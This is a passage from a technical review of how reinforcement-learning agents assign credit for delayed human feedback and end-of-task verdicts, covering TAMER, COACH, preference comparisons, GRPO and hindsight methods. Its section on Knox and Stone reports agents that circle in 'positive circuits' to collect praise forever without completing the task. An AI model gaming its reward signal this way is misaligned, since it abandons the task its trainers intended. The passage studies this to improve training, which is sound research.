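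Even when the delay is correct, people's standards can change, as the experiment with the virtual dog illustrated. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that people in the GUIDE study gave very different ratings to similar behavior in the maze games. They concluded that people's expectations had risen during training. They therefore use the ratings only to compare moments close together in time. They take ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and compare every pair, making 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to give higher scores to the preferred behavior.

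Unlike TAMER's window, the 5-second window limits comparisons to a period in which the trainer's standards probably stayed the same. It can't correct the delay, because if the ratings are attached to the wrong moments, the comparisons will be about the wrong moments too.

Ji and Chen used their reward models to continue training after the human feedback had ended. With the 15 best-scoring trainers, the agents did better than GUIDE's in all three games. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure game. Ji and Chen got the best results by having all 50 trainers' models vote on each comparison. In both maze games, those agents did better than agents trained on a detailed reward formula written by experts. Performance dropped when they removed either the 5-second window or the rule about ties. They used the same settings for everyone, and suggest that a short warm-up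 session could set them for each trainer.

### Slowing the agent down

A slow enough agent doesn't need a window. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent, for example, placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each piece separately. Waiting after every action wastes time, though, especially once the agent has learned the task.

Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, made the agent wait only when it was unsure. Their agent was a virtual dog that moved around a house and carried out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". Its uncertainty *H* was the entropy of its choice of action, a number that is 0 when one action is certainly best and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The time between actions, in seconds, was

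$$T = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1 + e^{-10(H-0.5)}}.$$

A confident dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds. A dog choosing between two equally likely actions took about 1.8 seconds per step, and the upper limit was 2 seconds.

Sixty people recruited online trained the dogs. The variable-speed dog needed fewer actions than one that always took 0.5 seconds per action, and not significantly more time. Compared with a dog that always took 2 seconds per action, it needed less time and about the same number of actions. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three. People gave explicit rewards or punishments more often when the variable-speed dog was moving slowly, which was when it was least sure what to do.

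Peng and colleagues wanted to encourage feedback and did not measure whether it reached the right action more often. The longer pauses should also help with that, since the average response times they cite range from about 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. However, of the participants who had a preference, 73% preferred the dog that moved at a constant speed, mostly because they found it easier to predict or control.

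### Learning which actions caused the reaction

All of these methods rely on a delay chosen in advance. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) instead tries to learn from data which recent actions caused a person to react. In the study, a person supervises a simulated car in traffic and reacts by taking over the controls when it drives badly, sometimes too late to prevent a crash. The car then learns by copying what the person did.

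Zhu and colleagues treated everything the car did in the 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and this worked poorly. They suggest that those steps included some good driving as well as bad, so the car learned to avoid both.

Their own method asks the supervisor for one extra piece of information, a label from 1 to 4 for how late the takeover was. A 1 means that the car had made only a minor mistake, such as drifting slightly, and a 4 means that it had crashed or could no longer be saved. The method then compares pairs of 30-step stretches, one that ended in a takeover and one that didn't. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second, the first must contain more bad driving in total. A cost model *c* learns to agree with these comparisons through

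$$P(\text{stretch 1 is worse}) = \frac{e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}}, \qquad C = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t).$$

As in TAMER's error, the model has to fit only the total for the window. An action equally common in both kinds of stretch doesn't help explain the takeovers, so training doesn't push the model to give it a high cost.

On a simulated highway, the resulting car crashed or broke a basic rule, such as staying on the road, in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a car that only copied the supervisor. An earlier method, which penalizes the driving just before a takeover, failed in 100% of runs, even after Zhu and colleagues adapted it to the longer delays. The differences were much smaller at a roundabout and an intersection. With cruder labels for lateness, the new method's failure rate on the highway rose to 58%. In addition to the comparisons, the model needed examples that Zhu and colleagues made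 by adding random errors to the supervisor's own actions. Without these examples, the car failed in 99% of runs.

A late reaction can also lose information that better crediting doesn't fully recover. If a supervisor takes over only just before a crash, the car gets examples of how to avoid a crash but not of how to stay out of trouble in the first place. In a separate test with a simulated walking figure and a simulated expert, a learner that only copied the expert scored 4,165 when takeovers were prompt and about 3,340 when they were late. The new method scored 3,863 with late takeovers, recovering more than half of the difference.

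There is still little evidence about how wide the window should be. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the choice of delay distribution as largely unexplored. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from demonstrations, compared windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second on one task and reported success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. A longer window may work better, but the standard deviations were about 45 percentage points and each setting had only five training runs.

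### From seconds to hours

Suppose the coding agent's 40 steps take three minutes each, and the reviewer rejects the work as soon as it is finished. The 4-second window from the bowling game would fall entirely within step 40. If the reviewer first spent 15 minutes reading the code, the window would contain no steps.

Stretching the window to cover the full two hours would again give every step an equal share of the blame. A curve that favored recent steps would, like discounting, give even less to step 3, the decisive step. A curve that favored early steps would suit this failure but not one where the mistake came at step 35. No single curve suits every failure, because the time between the mistake and the verdict depends on how much work remained after the mistake.

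The bowling trainers could also make up for imprecise credit by giving many signals, typically on the order of 1,000 in 15 minutes. If each verdict on the coding agent takes 15 minutes of reading, 1,000 verdicts would take 250 hours.

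## Eligibility traces and signals that already look ahead

An eligibility trace spreads a signal over past actions without a fixed window. It is a decaying running sum of past policy gradients, so moving the policy's parameters along it makes recent actions more likely, especially the latest ones. When a signal arrives, the training procedure moves the parameters along the trace for praise and against it for criticism. It doesn't need to look up individual actions, because the trace already combines their gradients.

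MacGlashan and colleagues use eligibility traces in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In a conventional actor-critic method, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, a human trainer takes the critic's role.

### Real-time COACH, line by line

Real-time COACH is the version for agents that act too quickly for a person to judge every action. The designer first chooses a learning rate α, a delay *d* counted in steps, and one or more decay rates λ between 0 and 1. Each decay rate has its own trace, which starts at zero. At every step *t*, the program then does four things:

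1. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out.
2. It observes the new situation and adds up any signals the trainer sent during the step. The total is *f*, so a trainer can praise more strongly by pressing several times.
3. It shrinks every trace by its own λ and adds the gradient for the action taken *d* steps ago:
$$e_\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, e_\lambda + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}).$$
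4. It changes the policy by the signal times the trace that the trainer has chosen:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e_\lambda.$$

If the trainer sends nothing, *f* is zero and the policy stays as it was, but the traces keep changing.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on their robot, which acts every 33 milliseconds, so a person's reaction time spans about 6 to 24 steps. They set *d* to 6, the short end of that range, and relied on the trace to cover longer delays. With λ = 0.95, credit halves about every 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. They also used a second trace with λ = 0.9999. The table gives the credit for an action relative to one taken exactly 6 steps before the signal.

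| Age of the action | Steps ago | Credit, λ = 0.95 | Credit, λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 s | 0–5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.66 s | 20 | 0.49 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 s | 24 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| 2 s | 61 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 1 minute | 1,818 | almost 0 | 0.83 |

With λ = 0.95, these credits add up to 20, rather than 1 as in TAMER's window, so a designer who changes λ also changes the size of the whole update. λ also applies per step, not per second. The car between the two hills acts every 150 milliseconds, so a λ of 0.95 would stretch the halving time to 2 seconds. Keeping it at 0.45 seconds would take a λ of about 0.79.

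### Training a robot in two minutes

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that sent +1, −1 or +4. The +1 and −1 signals used the trace with λ = 0.95, and +4 used the long trace.

Three of the behaviors were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. The other two combined skills. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. In the other, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder with the ball, and then pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

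The long trace made this possible because its credit takes almost four minutes to halve. Each behavior took less than two minutes to train, so even the first action would still have had about 70% of the credit of a recent one. The +4 therefore rewarded the whole approach. That is useful if the approach was good, but the same press after a clumsy approach would have strengthened the clumsy parts too.

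COACH learned all five behaviors. TAMER, with a flat window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned only the three simple ones. It could not learn from being lured with the ball because no signal reached back far enough, and it tended to forget old behaviors while learning new ones.

To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which TAMER consistently unlearned a correct behavior. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with many quick rewards, then taught it to drive forward, and then showed it both objects. The robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

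TAMER treats each signal as an example of the value it should predict. Suppose it predicts 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving forward, and staying then receives a single +1. The update moves the prediction for staying toward 1. If it moves a third of the way, the prediction falls to about 2.3, and driving forward now has the higher predicted value. In COACH, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

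The study was qualitative and used one expert trainer, so it doesn't show how often either method would succeed with ordinary users. The unlearning case is more convincing than the comparison as a whole because it follows directly from how TAMER updates its predictions.

### Late judgments and later judgments

Under Real-time COACH, the total credit for the action at step *t* is

$$\sum_{k\ge 0} \lambda^k f_{t+d+k},$$

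where each *f* is a signal that arrives after the delay. This is also the formula for a discounted return, with λ in the place of γ. A late judgment of this action and a prompt judgment of some later action go into the sum in exactly the same way. Whether the later signals belong there depends on what the trainer means by them.

Shah and colleagues examined the three possibilities introduced earlier using E-COACH, a variant of COACH whose trace doesn't decay within an attempt.

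If the signal is a one-step reward, an action's credit has to include later signals, as with the car's reversal. Shah and colleagues proved that the trace then produces, on average, the same update as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that credits each action with all the discounted rewards after it. TAMER does badly with one-step rewards because it picks the action with the best immediate signal.

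If each signal indicates whether an action agrees with a target policy, one signal is enough to evaluate one action. Shah and colleagues treat these signals, 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, as rewards in a second, invented task. The policy that earns the most reward in that task gets a 1 at every step, so it is the trainer's target policy. But their proof sums the rewards over a run that never ends. If the rewards stop when the agent reaches the goal, the agent may earn more by delaying its arrival.

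If the signal is an advantage, later signals cancel out on average. Suppose that a car in some situation goes right 75% of the time, for an expected return of +1, and left 25% of the time, for −1. The value of the situation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The advantage of going right is therefore +0.5, the advantage of going left is −1.5, and their average, weighted by how often the car does each, is zero. The same is true in every situation:

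$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s) = 0.$$

So the advantage signals that follow an action are expected to average zero, whatever situation the action leads to. A long trace adds these signals to the action's credit, but the average credit is still the action's own advantage.

A longer trace adds noise. If every step brings a signal with a similar spread, the credit for an action varies about three times as much as a single signal when λ = 0.95, and about 50 times as much when λ = 0.9999 over a two-minute session. Under advantage feedback, the trace should therefore be only long enough to cover the human delay.

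Crediting actions taken just after the one the trainer meant also does little harm. The agent chose them at random from its policy after the judged action was over, so the undeserved credit cancels out over many repetitions. It is therefore better to guess *d* too low than too high. A low guess still gives the intended action a reduced share of the credit, but with a high guess the action has not yet entered the trace when the signal arrives, so it gets none.

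All of this depends on trainers reporting advantages accurately, which the virtual-dog study only partly supported. The evidence against the one-step reward is stronger. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train virtual animals, first by judging isolated actions and then while the learner changed over time. In both experiments, a model that treats feedback as comments on actions fitted people's feedback better than one that treats it as rewards for the learner to maximize. Shah and colleagues cite a follow-up, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, as evidence that trainers don't typically give one-step rewards.

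A mismatch between the method and the kind of feedback can seriously impair learning. MacGlashan and colleagues tested three methods with simulated feedback on a small grid, where the agent had to walk around a row of bad squares to reach a goal. The methods included Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the sum of future rewards, and COACH, which ran without a trace (λ = 0). The researchers ran each combination of method and feedback type 99 times.

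| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalty on bad squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor |
| Approval of each correct action | Poor, went in circles | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage | Mostly poor, 14% still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, 29% never improved | Best |

In the first row, COACH reached reasonable behavior once it used a trace with λ = 0.9, though more slowly than Q-learning. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on a 10-by-10 grid, where E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. Q-learning can evidently work with approval and advantages in some tasks, but the first experiment is a reason not to rely on that.

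### The missing discount

Shah and colleagues object that the original COACH ignores the task's discount factor, γ. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five positions. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is better when 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so when γ is above 0.6. They argue that because COACH has no γ in its update, it behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left even when the task puts little value on future rewards.

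The example is less damaging than it looks, because λ can do part of the same job. With λ = 0.5, the trace would credit the first step left with 4 + 5 = 9 and the first step right with 10, so the agent would learn to go right. But λ can't give more weight to situations early in an attempt. The mathematical objective weights the situation at step *t* by γ^*t*, whereas COACH weights steps 0 and 10 equally.

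E-COACH supplies the missing factor. It starts a new trace for each attempt, drops λ, and multiplies each update by γ^*t*:

$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\gamma^t f e.$$

Shah and colleagues prove that this converges under all three kinds of feedback, but, as with policy-gradient methods generally, it may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. They accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that the original COACH converges to a good policy under advantage feedback, but dispute that it does so under reward and agreement feedback.

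The repair gives later signals much less weight. With γ = 0.99 and a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, a signal ten seconds into an attempt has less than 5% of the weight of one at the start. E-COACH also has no delay *d*, and its undecayed trace gives every earlier action an equal share of each signal. E-COACH is therefore better suited to proofs about what it converges to than to training a fast robot by hand.

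Nota (2019) points out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that many policy-gradient methods also leave out the factor. He proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective, and constructs a case where it leads to the worst possible policy.

### Collecting praise forever

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) provides the most direct evidence on how far ahead an agent should look. The agent learns a model of the trainer's signals, as TAMER does, and then chooses actions to maximize the predicted signals under different discount factors. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next signal, and near γ = 1 it gives later signals almost as much weight as the next one.

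With ordinary programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that projects using human reward had mostly chosen lower values, between 0.7 and 0.9, and that TAMER had used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a signal one second ahead counted for about 13% of its value. Nobody had previously noted or explained the pattern.

Knox and Stone's explanation starts with trainers' tendency to praise more than they criticize, which the kitchen players also showed. In data from earlier Tetris and car experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more praise than criticism a positive circuit. At γ = 1, its value is infinite because the agent can repeat it forever, so no reward for finishing the task can outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of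 0.5 per step is still worth about 50.

This also explains why Q-learning failed in the second row of the table above. The agent got +1 for each correct move and +5 at the goal, so the direct route of nine moves was worth about 13, while repeatedly stepping forward for +1 and back for 0 was worth about 50.

If trainers reported exact advantages, an agent would gain nothing from such a loop, because it would be doing no better than usual and its signals would average zero. Trainers' generosity alone is also harmless if it adds the same amount to every action's credit and the session never ends. It causes problems when finishing the task stops the agent from receiving further praise.

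Knox and Stone first tested this with the signals of the 19 people who had trained the car between the two hills. They built a model of each trainer's signals and let new agents learn from it for 4,000 attempts. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, which meant failing to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles. For every trainer, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though it failed the task at γ = 1.

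The earlier trainers had taught a short-sighted agent and might have taught a long-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone recruited new trainers online to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each of the 42 people in the final analysis trained an agent with one of five discount factors. The agents' success again fell as γ rose. Trainers adapted, and at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more criticism than praise. One trainer of an agent with γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting models contained at least one positive circuit.

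### When long-sighted learning works

Removing the penalty for finishing solves much of the problem. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment, changing only what happened when an agent reached the goal. The agent went straight back to the start, and its calculations treated what followed as part of the same session, so reaching the goal now led to more opportunities for praise. With 20 to 23 people in each group, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

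Long-sighted agents also seemed to have learned something about the goal, not only a route to it. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times in training and started them from each of ten squares off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at values below 0.9. A short-sighted agent has learned which moves earned approval, which helps little when one of those moves is blocked.

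However, these agents knew how every move would change their position, and they could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. Large tasks don't allow that, so practical methods concentrate on situations close to the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone used such a method, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the goal, up from 70. They suspect that generous praise was again the cause. Familiar squares had positive values while unexplored ones were still at zero, so the agent tended to stay where it had already been, and the trainer had no chance to praise anything near the goal.

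Adding a pit that counted as failure produced broadly the same pattern. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for current applications, and research into long-sighted learning on tasks that don't end. Their grid tasks were small and their trainers used only two keys, so the best discount factor for other tasks remains an open question. Still, the result suggests caution about COACH's longest traces. A trace with λ = 0.95 covers less than a second of robot time, but one with λ = 0.9999 extends minutes ahead, and a trainer who used it for all praise might create the same loops.

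### Replaying old feedback

Traces use each signal only once, but neural networks usually need to see each example many times, which is a problem when a person supplies the examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces Deep COACH, a method that stores the feedback and reuses it. Deep COACH learned from screen images in the video game Minecraft.

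Every time the trainer sends a signal, Deep COACH stores a window of experience that ends with the action the signal is about, assuming a one-step delay. The window goes back to the previous signal or ten steps, whichever is shorter. At each training step, the program picks 16 stored windows at random and builds a new trace for each. It multiplies each trace by that window's signal and updates the policy with the average of these products. With λ = 0.35, credit drops to 35% one step back and about 4% three steps back, so the ten-step limit hardly matters.

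The stored actions came from older versions of the policy, and a collection of old actions contains too many of the ones the agent used to prefer. Deep COACH corrects for this by multiplying each gradient by a ratio before adding it to the trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{now}}(a\mid s).$$

If an action had a probability of 0.6 when the agent took it and the current policy gives it 0.1, it counts for a sixth as much. If the current policy gives it 0.9, it counts for 1.5 times as much.

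In principle, the ratio also helps when a trainer's standards rise. If every old signal in a given situation is too generous by the same amount, the excess cancels out on average, as long as the agent originally sampled its actions from the policy. Deep COACH instead always takes the most probable action, because Arumugam and colleagues found that a random mixture of actions is hard for a person to judge. They acknowledge that this departs from the theory behind the ratio. The excess may then not cancel, so praise for a detour that was once an improvement can keep strengthening the detour after the agent should have abandoned it.

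Deep COACH also rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to equal, so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely. The original COACH, run on the same image features with a simpler policy, sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not change it.

Two of the researchers trained the agents on two tasks, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but it stopped frequently on patrol. Arumugam and colleagues saw it turn left and right in a loop, which they attribute to overlap between the credit windows of successive signals. Both methods sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered, but some Deep TAMER agents never did. The comparison is weak evidence of how untrained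 users would fare, because it covers only five runs of the first task and three of the second, and the researchers had tuned the settings informally over a long period. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), a later extension, addresses feedback that contains errors and still treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage.

Eligibility traces have also returned in the training of language models. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training these models give the same signal to every token (a word or piece of a word). *GRPO-$\lambda$* (2025) adapts the eligibility trace to weight tokens differently, and reports an average gain of 3 points on five benchmarks over GRPO, a widely used method that weights all tokens equally.

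## Turning one end-of-task verdict into credit for each step

Credit windows and eligibility traces depend on when a signal arrives. If a person instead judges a recorded stretch of behavior as a whole, the timing no longer matters. The training procedure then has one judgment for many steps and can work out each step's credit only by comparing stretches.

### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors picked the better clip, called the pair a tie or said the two couldn't be compared. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, and each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. About an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that is hard to specify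 with a reward formula.

The program learns a reward *r̂* for each step, and assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t),$$

where *o* is what the agent observed and *a* is what it did. If the rewards add up to 2 in one clip and 1 in the other, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the figure to 71%.

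The formula has no discounting, so a step's position in a clip doesn't matter. After one comparison, training pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred clip equally. A good step gets a higher reward than its neighbors only after many comparisons, once it has appeared in preferred clips more often than they have.

Short clips reduce the human effort those comparisons take. Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier projects that showed people whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort. They also found that people compared clips almost as quickly as single moments, and that each clip comparison was much more useful than a comparison of single moments.

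### Do people add up rewards or regrets?

Suppose the car between the two hills loses a point for every moment it hasn't reached the top. One clip shows it reversing up the left slope to gain momentum, and another of the same length shows it rocking uselessly at the bottom. Both clips have the same total reward, so the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random, but anyone who understands the task would choose the first clip.

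Knox and colleagues proposed a different formula in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best ones available. The new formula replaces each step's reward with its optimal advantage *A**, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{-\text{regret}_1}}{e^{-\text{regret}_1}+e^{-\text{regret}_2}}, \qquad \text{regret} = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

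A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), gives an example of two clips that each earn −2, one with a regret of 4. If the other contained only best actions, its regret would be 0, and the regret-based formula would predict that people prefer it 98% of the time, compared with 50% under the summed-reward formula.

In the 2022 experiments, regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it were also better. The 2022 paper left tests with deep neural networks for later work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the summed-reward formula remains attractive because it is simpler and much existing research builds on it. The regret formula also requires the strong assumption that people know what the best action would have been. *SP3O* (2026)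 assumes only that people can see how the agent tends to behave and extrapolate from that.

The participants in the virtual-dog experiment seemed to do some of both.

If people judge clips by regret but the program treats their judgments as comparisons of summed rewards, it learns advantages instead of rewards. An agent that maximized exact optimal advantages would still behave well, because the advantages along any course of action add up to at most zero. But nobody can tell from comparisons of equally long clips whether every step's number is too high by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the learned rewards to average zero, which gives any better-than-average step a positive reward. In a task that ends at the goal, this could create a loop like the one in which Knox and Stone's agents collected praise forever.

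The dispute matters less for finished work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that the two formulas agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events. Two complete attempts by the coding agent at the same repair come close to meeting these conditions. Both formulas then rank the attempt with the better result higher, but neither identifies the step that made it better.

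### Predicting the verdict at every step

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced return decomposition, which trains a second network to predict the final result from each partial trajectory. Each step's credit is the change it causes in the prediction. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) writes this as

$$r_{t+1} = g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t) - g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t-1),$$

where *g* is the prediction. With accurate predictions, step 3 of the coding agent's rejected run would get −1.4, the same credit as its advantage. The first two steps would share +0.5, the prediction after step 2, so the credits for all 40 steps add up to the verdict of −1. A useful action can earn positive credit even in a failed run.

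Errors in the predictions carry over into the credits. According to the original RUDDER paper, the network has trouble with very long sequences, and the method may create spurious rewards. The network also needs many finished runs. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER for a small test task, the predictor starts training only after more than 256 runs with at least two different results. At 15 minutes per verdict, judging 256 runs would take a human reviewer about 64 hours.

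### One score for all 40 steps

Language models make the second network expensive. A critic as large as the agent itself takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids the critic by running the agent several times on the same task and comparing the results. Run *i* gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

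where *R*ᵢ is the run's result, μ is the group's mean and σ is its standard deviation. Training then applies this one number to every token the agent wrote during the run.

Suppose the coding agent attempts the same repair four times, and the reviewer accepts two attempts and rejects two. The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the accepted runs get +1 and the rejected runs get −1. In a rejected run, step 3 gets −1, as do the two reasonable steps before it and the 37 competent steps after it.

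If the reviewer accepts only one of the four attempts, that attempt gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four get the same verdict, there is nothing to compare, so the agent learns nothing from them. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to groups whose results nearly agree, which are typically very easy or very hard tasks. In some tasks they subtract the mean without dividing.

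Another problem is that GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Once the agent has opened the wrong file, it has only a 5% chance of acceptance. A rejection is then expected and provides very little evidence about step 20, but GRPO penalizes that step as though the agent had still had a 50% chance.

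As with any shared verdict, these errors average out over enough runs, but in practice they may do harm before then. Zhang describes the RAGEN experiment, in which agents trained on end-of-task rewards fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same actions, such as calling one tool with the same inputs. The experiment suggests that this failure can happen, but doesn't show that it happens in all long tasks.

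In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents. They found that researchers in both training and evaluation had responded to uninformative final results by constructing signals for individual steps. In GRPO training, this usually means adding a correction to the shared score.

### Comparing actions taken from the same situation

Several runs of the same task often pass through the same situation. A shopping agent may return to the same page of search results, and a household robot may re-enter a room. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, finds these repeated situations after the runs have finished and compares what the agent did each time.

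Each action is first given a discounted return. When the only reward *R* comes at the end of a run of *T* steps, the return of step *t* is *γ*^(*T*−*t*)*R*. GiGPO then compares that return with the returns of all actions taken from the same situation *s*, and adds the result to the run's GRPO score:

$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \frac{\gamma^{T-t}R - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{run}} + \omega A^{\text{step}}_t.$$

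The weight ω sets the size of the correction.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online store. In one run, the agent opens the wrong product from the search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the right product. The three clicks on the results page then have these credits:

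| Click on the results page | Steps before the purchase | Discounted return | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 1 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Wrong product | 3 | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Next page | never bought | 0 | −1.41 |

The ranking is correct, but the wrong product still gets clearly positive credit. It ranks below the right product only because the detour delayed the purchase.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on WebShop and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. GiGPO's success rates were more than 9 percentage points higher than GRPO's on WebShop and more than 12 points higher on ALFWorld, with almost no extra computing time.

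The coding agent would benefit less. Suppose all four runs begin with the same two steps, and at step 3 two runs open the right file and two open the wrong one. Without discounting and with ω = 1, opening the wrong file gets −2 instead of −1. From step 4 onward, the accepted and rejected runs work on different files. If no later situation recurs, GiGPO cannot compare actions from those steps, and the competent steps in the rejected runs still get −1.

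### Asking how likely the action was, given the result

Another way to credit a step is to ask whether knowing the result makes the action look more likely. Suppose that the coding agent opens the right file 78% of the time. It then has a 95% chance of acceptance, compared with 5% after opening the wrong file. Among accepted runs, about 98.5% will have opened the right file. The hindsight ratio divides the action's probability given success by its ordinary probability:

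$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{action}\mid \text{situation, success})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{situation})}.$$

This ratio is 98.5/78, or about 1.26, for the right file and 1.5/22, or about 0.07, for the wrong one. An action that makes no difference to success has a ratio of 1.

Tan and colleagues estimate the ratio ρ with the language model itself. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and recalculates each action's probability. It averages the log-probabilities over the action's tokens, so that longer actions aren't penalized, and converts the average back into a score. It then divides this score by the run's average score to estimate ρ and clips the result to a fixed range. HCAPO multiplies ρ by the discounted return, standardizes the product within the group and adds it to the GRPO score. In successful runs, it discards any negative correction.

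With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO achieved success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Spreading some of the credit to neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%.

The score may not measure a step's contribution, though. The ratio should compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the result, but Tan and colleagues replace the second probability with the average score in the run. A routine action that is easy to predict even without knowing the result may therefore get a high score. And if a failed run has a return of 0, multiplying the ratio by the return always gives 0, so HCAPO can single out the choice of the right file in an accepted run but not the choice of the wrong file in a rejected one.

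Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, showed that the ratio is sometimes available without asking the model anything. They assume that each action always leads to the same next situation, and that the chance of success depends only on the current situation. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{next situation})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{current situation})}.$$

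For the wrong file, this is 5% divided by 75%, again about 0.07. GraphHCA takes the logarithm of this ratio, so the right file gets about +0.2 and the wrong file about −2.7.

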